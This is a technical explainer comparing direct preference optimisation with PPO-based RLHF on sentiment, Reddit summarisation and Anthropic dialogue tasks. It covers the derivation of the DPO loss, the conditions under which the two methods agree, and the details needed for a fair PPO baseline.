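# Comparing direct preference methods with PPO-based RLHF on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue: how to make and judge a fair comparison

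## Preference training by PPO and by direct methods, and the three tasks used to compare them

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, and usually a round of imitating example responses. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to change how the model writes. There are two main ways to do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to score highly, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Direct preference methods train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model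 or reinforcement learning. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Both approaches can start from the same data and in theory have the same objective, but published studies disagree about which produces the better model.

### Example responses, preference pairs and the reward model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives $\pi(y\mid x)$, the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$. As a distribution over responses, the model is a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions.

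In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(y\mid x)$ over the examples. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this pulls the policy towards the distribution of whoever wrote the examples. Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model, and a frozen copy of that model usually serves as the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the fixed point for measuring how far the policy has moved during training.

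The next step is to collect preference pairs. A labeller sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one, with $y_w$ denoting the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Labellers could instead mark each response out of ten, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks.

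To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred over the other. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these chances, so the scores have no natural zero. For this reason, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, warns against ranking preference datasets by their reward scores.

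The model also assumes that preferences are consistent, but a group's preferences may not be. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three people, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. PPO-based RLHF and DPO both make this assumption, so it does not favour either of them.

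The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually a copy of the SFT model with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Let $m = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$ be the margin by which it scores the preferred response above the other. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$-\log\sigma(m) = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

which is small when the reward model puts the preferred response well above the other one. This is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two scores.

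### The shared objective, and what PPO does with it

With a reward model in hand, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy generates. The second is a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those same responses. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms it is measured in nats. At 5 nats per response, a typical response from the policy is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started.

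The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation learned from data. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Text consists of discrete choices, so a trainer cannot simply differentiate the objective through the sampled words. PPO works from samples instead, in a loop:

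1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the trainer subtracts β times the log-ratio between policy and reference.
3. A second network, the value model or critic, predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. Setting these predictions against what followed gives each token an *advantage*, positive if things went better than predicted and negative if they went worse.
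4. The trainer makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less so, by a limited amount, and goes back to the start with fresh responses.

The limit in the last step gives PPO its character. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of a token's new probability to the probability it had when the policy wrote the response, and $\hat{A}$ its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

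$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

For example, if ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further. Clipping keeps the policy from moving far based on one batch of noisy advantage estimates.

A PPO result reflects the algorithm and also several choices in this loop that are separate from the objective. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the value model its own parameters, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training, and they initialised it from the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments they had the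 trainer adjust β during training to reach a chosen divergence. A standard PPO run also needs four networks (policy, reference, reward model and value model), two of which are trained at once, so there are many ways to get it wrong.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO begins with the same objective and notices that, on paper, it has an exact solution. Move the penalty inside the average and divide by −β, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

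$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

The reward term equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, so it can join the denominator of the fraction. The denominator is then $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is nearly a probability distribution but does not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all possible responses, the *partition function* $Z(x)$, repairs that. What remains is the KL divergence between π and this repaired distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on π at all. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the repaired distribution itself:

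$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference can give only two responses, equally likely, and one has a reward higher by 1, the best policy gives that response 73% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99.99% of the time when β is 0.1.

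Nobody can use this formula to train a model as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write. The second step of the derivation is to turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The third step puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses and cancels:

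$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

For the fourth, put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where the unknown optimum stood, and choose the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. With $h_\theta(y)$ as shorthand for the log-ratio $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the loss to minimise is

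$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of $r_\phi$. Rafailov and colleagues call that quantity the implicit reward, hence their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The policy that minimises this loss is also the optimum of the PPO objective only under idealised conditions on the data and the model.

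The loss depends on the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the other response −42. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. After some training the policy gives −38 and −45. The log-ratios are now +2 and −3, a gap of 5 nats. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, the argument of σ is 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.47.

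Suppose instead that training had made *both* responses less likely, with log-probabilities of −43 and −50. The log-ratios would be −3 and −8, but the gap would still be 5 and the loss still 0.47, because the DPO loss depends only on the gap. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes this as a subtle risk of the method and shows a training run on a small model, Olmo 1B, in which the margin widens while the preferred response can become less likely.

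The loss also weights each pair's contribution to the gradient in proportion to $\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the argument of σ above. The weight of the example pair has therefore dropped from 0.50 to 0.38, and a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little effect. This weighting seems to be needed, because when Rafailov and colleagues raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of the others without it, the resulting model filled its summaries of Reddit posts with one word repeated over and over.

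Many variants of DPO followed, often differing from it by a line of code. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the log-ratios towards a fixed target of $1/(2\beta)$. At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so the pair above would already have an IPO loss of zero, while DPO would continue to widen the gap. KTO, named after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs, using what the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a utility model from prospect theory. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference policy, scores a response by its average log-probability per token, and requires the preferred response to score higher by a set margin.

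### Online and offline training

PPO is an online method, so every batch consists of responses the policy has just generated, and the training data changes as the policy does. DPO is usually offline. Its preference pairs are collected before training begins, so the policy gets no feedback on the responses it learns to give during training. However, DPO needs less compute because it generates no responses during training. Since its responses are fixed, a trainer can also compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory by about half. PPO can learn from prompts that nobody has labelled, because the reward model supplies the scores.

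Older papers also use "online" and "offline" in a second sense. Ziegler and colleagues call data collection online when labellers keep judging new samples from the improving policy and the reward model is retrained on their answers, and offline when all the labels concern samples from the original model. PPO samples from the current policy in both cases. DPO also has online versions, which Zeng and colleagues mention as a possible remedy when the policy's responses have drifted away from those in the preference data. A comparison of offline DPO with online PPO therefore changes both the loss and the source of the responses.

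Developers now use DPO mostly as one inexpensive stage among several, as in the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, and Lambert judges that it produces a solid model but not the best one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as the dominant reinforcement learning method. GRPO is related to PPO but drops the value model and judges each response against the average reward of several responses to the same prompt.

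### The three tasks

**Continuing a text with positive sentiment.** Ziegler and colleagues introduced this task to test RLHF where they knew the right answer. They gave the model an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and had it write 24 more. They replaced human judges with a simulated labeller that always chose the continuation with the higher score from a classifier, which was trained on Amazon product reviews to tell positive from negative. That score is the *true reward*, the quantity that defines success, and a researcher can compute it exactly for any response. They could therefore also estimate the highest reward attainable at each KL divergence and see how near PPO came. Besides guarding against a faulty reward model, the KL penalty keeps the continuation readable and on topic, since a policy that maximised sentiment alone would write incoherent text.

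The film-review task came later, when Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) included a version in a benchmark of language tasks for reinforcement learning, in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*. The model receives part of a review from the 2011 IMDb dataset and must complete it positively. They scored fluency separately from sentiment. Rafailov and colleagues used the film reviews for DPO, with only the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review as the prompt. Their SFT model wrote four completions for each of 25,000 prompts, which gave six pairs per prompt and 150,000 pairs in total. A sentiment classifier marked the more positive completion in each pair as preferred. The task is artificial, and its labels are far less noisy than human labels would be. It is also the only one of the three tasks in which the winner is not open to dispute.

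**Summarising Reddit posts.** Users of Reddit, an online forum, often add a short summary to long posts under the heading TL;DR, "too long; didn't read". The TL;DR dataset holds about 3 million posts with these summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had already trained models on it, but the models mostly copied whole sentences from the post, perhaps because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues tried again, supervising the labellers more closely and selecting posts more strictly. They kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, and only those whose original summary was 24 to 48 tokens long, so that length would influence the judgements less. This left 123,169 posts, of which they held out about 5% for validation. They collected and released 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of these posts. Labellers judged each summary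 by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read nothing else.

Stiennon and colleagues give the example of a post by a 20-year-old man who is about to go on his first ever date, plans to cycle to the beach and wants advice. The SFT model's summary mentions a date, a girl he met a few days ago and the beach. The summary from the model trained on human feedback adds that it is his first date, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous and excited. Labellers have to judge differences of this size tens of thousands of times. Stiennon and colleagues chose not to use the more common news dataset, CNN/DailyMail, because copying does too well on it. Their labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary.

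The third task, answering queries, uses conversations that Anthropic collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they chose between two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they chose. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* response, so the rejected response counts as the better one. The harmlessness conversations therefore tend to get worse as they continue. Bai and colleagues believed this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have crowdworkers choose the less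 harmful response instead.

The collection has three parts. The first has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons of responses from a model not yet trained on these preferences. The second has 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons of responses from a system that sampled several, most often 16, and kept the one an early reward model scored highest. The third has 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness, of responses from models already trained with RLHF. Much of the data therefore consists of responses from models quite unlike the one a later researcher will train on it.

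The labels are also noisy. Crowdworkers followed their own sense of what was helpful, did little fact-checking, and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Anthropic's researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, whereas Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had agreed with the researchers on 77% of summaries. Rafailov and colleagues tested on the subset of these dialogues that had a single query and a single response. *Rufus-Air* still uses the prompts for reinforcement learning, but all the scores come from a recent open reward model instead of the old labels.

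Summarisation and dialogue have no true reward to measure, so researchers ask a person or a strong language model to judge each new response against a fixed alternative, such as the Reddit author's own summary. They report the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the new response.

### Three headline results

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) reported that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO-based RLHF and matched or improved on it in summarisation and dialogue, while being much simpler to run. But in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) worked carefully on the details of PPO and found that it surpassed the other methods "in all cases", on tests ranging from dialogue to code generation. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher (2025) ran extensive searches over the settings of each algorithm on the Reddit and Anthropic data. PPO was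 not among the consistent leaders, which were IPO, DPO, GRPO, a much older and simpler policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, and best-of-n, which samples n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The three studies used different models, judges and amounts of tuning. The only data they share are Anthropic's dialogues, and their results on those also conflict.

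## What a comparison should hold equal, and when the two methods should agree

Two studies can disagree about whether DPO or PPO is better without either being wrong, because they may be answering different questions:

1. Given a reward and a penalty on divergence, which method reaches the higher value of the objective?
2. Given one set of human labels, which whole pipeline produces better responses?
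3. Given one budget, which method produces better responses?

A set-up that is fair for one of these can be unfair for another.

| | Same objective | Same human labels | Same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model and reference policy | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Preference pairs | Equal, with labels that follow the reward in the objective | Equal | May differ, if labels count towards the budget |
| Extra prompts without labels | Equal | May differ | May differ |
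| Reward information | Equal: both methods learn from pairs, or both can query the reward | Only what the pairs contain | May differ, at its price |
| Reward-model size | Same as the policy, or no reward model if the reward is known | May differ | May differ |
| Compute | Enough for each method to converge | Enough for each method to converge | Equal |

A study should still report whatever it lets differ, so that readers can work out which method the difference favours. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model, a version of the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, but PPO also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts. This is fair in a comparison of pipelines, since the ability to use such posts is part of what PPO offers, but in a comparison of optimisation methods it gives PPO extra data. DPO still won, and the result is stronger because PPO had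 that data.

Their dialogue experiment doesn't properly answer any of the three questions. No SFT model existed for the task, so they made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and ran DPO from there. For PPO they took a model that other people had trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. They then used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. The experiment usefully shows that DPO did about as well as best-of-128, but not how DPO compares with PPO run from the same SFT model.

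Both methods should have the same information about the reward, a condition that is easy to overlook. In the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues ran PPO once with a reward model fitted to the preference pairs and once with the sentiment classifier's own score, a variant they call PPO-GT (for "ground truth"). PPO-GT gets an exact score for every new response, whereas DPO is trained only on which of two responses was more positive. If PPO-GT had won, the result would not have shown whether the algorithm or the extra information was responsible.

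### Five conditions for agreement

DPO and PPO-based RLHF should end at the same policy if five conditions hold:

1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the hidden reward in that model is the reward in the objective.
2. The reference policy has full support, meaning that it gives every response a probability above zero. Rafailov and colleagues assume this in their theorem on the implicit reward.
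3. The preference pairs cover the possible responses well enough to fix their rewards relative to one another.
4. The policy class contains the optimal policy. The policy class is the set of all distributions that the model can represent under some setting of its parameters. For RLHF, the set of possible reward models must also contain the true reward.
5. Optimisation is exact, so the pairs are unlimited and every training stage reaches the best value of its loss.

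Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that under such conditions both methods reach the highest possible value of the objective. In a careful comparison, the methods would then differ in the resources they use but not in quality.

In practice, the conditions for the two methods to be equivalent are far from met. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call the equivalence "folklore" because it requires the implicit reward to be right for every response, while supervised learning can guarantee at most a small average error on responses like those in the training data.

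The Bradley–Terry condition matters less for a comparison than the other four conditions. If it fails, both methods fit the same wrong model to the same labels, so they can agree while both miss the best policy. In the sentiment task, for example, the labels recorded which of two responses the classifier scored higher, but not by how much. DPO and PPO with a learned reward both lack that information, but PPO-GT doesn't.

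### When the reference policy favours the worse response

In May 2026 Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argued for a further condition. Write δ for $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)$, which is positive when a policy makes the preferred response the more probable of the two. The formula for the best policy then gives

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

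where Δr is the difference in reward. Suppose that $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −3, so the reference policy makes the worse response about 20 times as probable as the better one. With a reward difference of 1 and β at 0.5, the optimum is −3 + 2 = −1. The best policy still makes the worse response 2.7 times as probable. Nothing has gone wrong, since moving any further would cost more in divergence than it gained in reward.

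Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if δ* is positive for every pair in the data. They reason that the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as δ rises, so DPO pushes δ towards infinity while RLHF stops at −1.

 That argument leaves out the labels that go the other way. With a reward difference of 1, the better response wins 73% of comparisons and loses 27%. The average DPO loss over both outcomes is

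$$-0.73\,\log\sigma(z) - 0.27\,\log\sigma(-z), \qquad z=\beta(\delta-\delta_{\text{ref}})$$

and it is smallest at z = 1, where δ = −3 + 1/0.5 = −1. That is exactly the RLHF optimum. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, DPO does push δ upwards without limit. But a reward model fitted to the same single label widens its reward gap without limit too, and the policy that PPO aims for moves with it. The sign of δ* therefore doesn't separate the two methods.

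Yang and colleagues found that their condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. Δr/β averaged only 0.20, while $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69, so 45.5% is close to the share of pairs on which the reference policy favoured the worse response. Length probably explains some of these pairs, since a longer response usually has a lower total probability.

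An optimal policy can rank many pairs wrongly, so the share of pairs a policy ranks correctly is a poor measure of either method. The optimum also depends on the reference policy. If $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ had been 0, the optimum would have been +2, so DPO and PPO runs that start from different SFT models have different optimal policies even with identical data. When Yang and colleagues deliberately degraded the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, DPO's length-adjusted win rate on a chat benchmark was 15–17%, against 24–28% for their own variant with an added margin. They did not run PPO, so we can't tell from this experiment whether it would have done better.

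### Responses that nobody compared

Xu and colleagues give a small example in which DPO goes wrong and PPO doesn't. It has no prompt and three possible responses. The reference policy gives the responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data consist of one pair, in which $y_1$ is preferred to $y_2$. Let a and b be the trained policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$.

1. The gap between the two log-ratios is $\log(a/0.5)-\log(b/0.5)$, which is $\log(a/b)$.
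2. The DPO loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(\beta\log(a/b))$, which simplifies to $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$.
3. This reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0, for any a above zero.
4. The policy (1, 0, 0) is thus a minimum, but so is (0.1, 0, 0.9), which nearly always gives a response that nobody compared with anything.

PPO cannot end at the second policy. Its optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a finite factor, so a response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability. Xu and colleagues conclude that every PPO solution also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions.

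The example relies heavily on the zero probability. DPO's theorem excludes zero probabilities, and a language model's output layer gives every token at least some probability. Song and colleagues also object that a preference that never varies implies an unlimited reward difference, and that the example lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount.

Part of the argument still holds if the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, because the DPO loss is the same as before and still doesn't determine the probability of $y_3$. More labels on the same pair don't determine it either. If $y_1$ wins three comparisons out of four, the loss fixes the ratio of a to b but not how much probability is left for $y_3$.

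PPO's protection is now much weaker, however, because the reward model has no data on $y_3$ either and must extrapolate. At β = 0.1, if it scores $y_3$ just 0.61 higher than $y_1$, PPO's optimum makes $y_3$ nine times as probable as $y_1$. With full support, both methods therefore have the same gap in their data, but different things determine the probability of $y_3$. In DPO, it depends on how training on the other two responses affects $y_3$ through the shared parameters. In PPO, it depends on the reward model's extrapolated score, and the trainer also computes the KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, including any $y_3$.

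Xu and colleagues tested a case of this kind with eight prompts, eight responses and small neural networks. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some of these outside responses too highly, but PPO, with its explicit penalty, kept their probabilities low.

Song and colleagues generalised the point. They prove that if the learned reward, explicit or implicit, has mean squared error ε on responses from the reference policy, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most a multiple of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where C is the largest value of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over all policies. For RLHF, C need only cover policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$, where R′ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give.

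They also give a stricter counterexample, in which DPO's implicit reward is only slightly wrong. If it is too low by 0.01 on both of the covered responses and β is 0.1, about 9.5% of the probability moves to the third response. The reference policy again gives that response zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. For a real language model, C is finite but enormous, so the guarantee for DPO is nearly worthless, though this doesn't prove that DPO fails. RLHF could fail in the same way if the reward model's scores were unbounded, but trainers usually clip or normalise rewards, which rules that out.

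An experiment by Song and colleagues supports the explanation. They added a KL penalty on freshly sampled responses to DPO, with no new labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, divergence fell from 69 to 49 nats and the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, averaged over three training runs. If DPO trails PPO in a comparison, it is therefore worth measuring each policy's KL divergence on its own samples. A much larger divergence for DPO would suggest poor coverage.

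### When the model cannot represent the best policy

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, October 2025) shows that DPO can fail even with unlimited data, exact optimisation and a uniform reference policy, if only the condition on the policy class does not hold.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't make A more probable without making B less probable. Training starts at θ = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the average reward is 2.

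Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. A wins 73% of them, and with β at 1 the DPO loss is smallest near θ = 1. The policy then gives A 67% of the time, C 24% and B, the best response, only 9%, and the average reward falls to 1.85. If nearly all the comparisons were between A and B instead, θ would settle near −0.5, B would rise to 51% and the average reward to 2.20. DPO in effect fits the true reward as closely as its policy class allows, and pairs with more comparisons count for more in the fit.

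RLHF avoids this error if its reward model can score each response independently. With unlimited data, even rare comparisons involving B are enough to learn all three rewards up to a constant, and PPO then moves θ in the right direction. But a reward model with the same one-parameter restriction would learn the same wrong reward as DPO, and PPO would end at the same policy. RLHF's advantage in this example therefore comes from the reward model's extra freedom, not from online sampling.

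The uniform reference policy covers every response, so good coverage alone does not guarantee that DPO finds the optimum. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' theorem, which assumes an accurate implicit reward, because no policy in Gopalan and colleagues' class has one.

It is less clear how much this matters for a model with billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free correction to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset. Llama-3.1-8B started at 25.4% on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. After training on a general preference dataset, it scored 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. The difference is large, but there was no PPO run to compare with, and the corrections might help for some other reason.

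Shi and colleagues work out which method misspecification favours, assuming exact optimisation:

- If the reward model can express the true reward but the policy cannot express the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO.
- If the policy can express the optimum but the reward model cannot express the true reward, DPO does at least as well as RLHF.
- If both fall short, either can win. They tie if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards.

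They checked this with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward and an online version of DPO. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, while DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model.

The size of the reward model can therefore determine which method does better. In practice, the reward model is sometimes much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 OpenAI system with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy. Anyone who finds a gap between the methods in such a setup should repeat the comparison with a reward model the same size as the policy before attributing the gap to the algorithm.

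### Limited data and imperfect optimisation

Even when the policy and the reward model are the same size, the policy's task may be harder. A reward model only has to score finished responses, while a policy that serves as its own reward model must also represent, at every token, the expected reward of each possible continuation. That expectation depends on the reference policy as well as the reward.

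Shi and colleagues prove that this can make DPO need more data than a separate reward model. In a task with two-token responses, d features and n preference pairs, the error in DPO's implicit reward shrinks no faster than $d/n$. If only k of the features affect the reward, a separate reward model can achieve an error of about $k\log d/n$. They cite an estimate that 4.2–7.5% of features matter in practice. With 4,000 features and 5% of them relevant, $k\log d/n$ is smaller than $d/n$ by a factor of about 2.4, ignoring the theorem's unknown constants. To achieve the lower error, the reward model also needs a training method that favours sparse solutions, which the usual loss does not.

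Their experiments support this. With 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a separate reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data became scarcer. To test for this effect, one can train both methods on subsets of the pairs of different sizes. If PPO's lead shrinks as the number of pairs grows, data efficiency is a likely cause.

Shi and colleagues also use their theory to explain the published results. They attribute PPO's lead in Xu and colleagues' study to a perfect reward signal, and DPO's lead on sentiment in Rafailov and colleagues' study to a weak reward model, which started from GPT-2-large and trained for only three epochs. A weak reward model explains only part of the sentiment result, because DPO also beat PPO-GT, which used the true reward instead of a learned one. Under exact optimisation, PPO-GT would have found the best policy the network could represent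 at each β, and DPO could not have earned more reward at the same divergence. Because DPO did earn more, those PPO-GT runs must have stopped short of the optimum.

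## Building a PPO baseline strong enough to compare against

When PPO loses to DPO, the cause may be a poor training run rather than the method. PPO is easy to run badly because its networks affect one another throughout training, creating a feedback loop that offline DPO doesn't have. For example, if the value model misjudges a batch, the policy learns from wrong advantages and then generates the next batch that the value model learns from.

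### The choices in a PPO run

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced Stiennon and colleagues' work on Reddit summaries and documented more than 20 details that the original paper had mostly left to its code. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each size. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for one separately at each stage. SFT took one pass over 116,722 human summaries, and the reward model took one pass over 92,858 preference pairs. PPO then trained on a million responses in batches of 512, with β at 0.05.

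They initialised the value model from the reward model, as Stiennon and colleagues had done. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes starting from a pretrained language model instead. The choice matters most early in training, when an untrained value model gives nearly random advantages and the policy updates on them. Even a reward model is a rough starting point, because its training affects only the score at the end of a response. In one example, a 1B reward model's outputs at earlier tokens were mostly between −7 and −4, although the finished summary scored 0.65.

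Huang and colleagues also turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, a token's probability changes each time the model computes it, so PPO's ratio ρ differs from 1 before any update and the estimate of the KL divergence becomes unreliable.

The reward model learns to score a response only at the end token, which marks where the response stops, so a response without one has no meaningful score. Many trainers also use the end token as padding to fill out short responses. The loss ignores padding, so it ignores the end token too, and the SFT model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues avoided this with a separate padding token. During PPO they always sampled 53 tokens, the length of the longest human summary, and cut each response at its end token. They gave any response without an end token a score of −1.

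Giving unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1 penalises them only if finished summaries usually score higher. Reward scores have no natural zero, so Huang and colleagues first shifted theirs to make the human summaries average 0. Their 6.9B reward model still gave two summaries from the 1B SFT model scores of −3.4 and −4.0. With scores like these, a policy would score higher by not finishing. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open implementation based on this work, recommends subtracting a fixed penalty from the score instead, which largely avoids the problem.

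Advantage normalisation subtracts the mean of the advantages in a batch and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps updates a similar size whatever the scale of the reward. Huang and colleagues used it by default but made reward normalisation, which divides the rewards by their standard deviation, optional. With reward normalisation, the summaries became shorter and won less often. But among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so reward normalisation seems to have affected length more than quality.

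The right KL coefficient, β, depends on the reward model. The best policy depends on the reward divided by β, so doubling the spread of the scores has the same effect as halving β. Copying β from another study makes sense only if the two reward models give scores on a similar scale.

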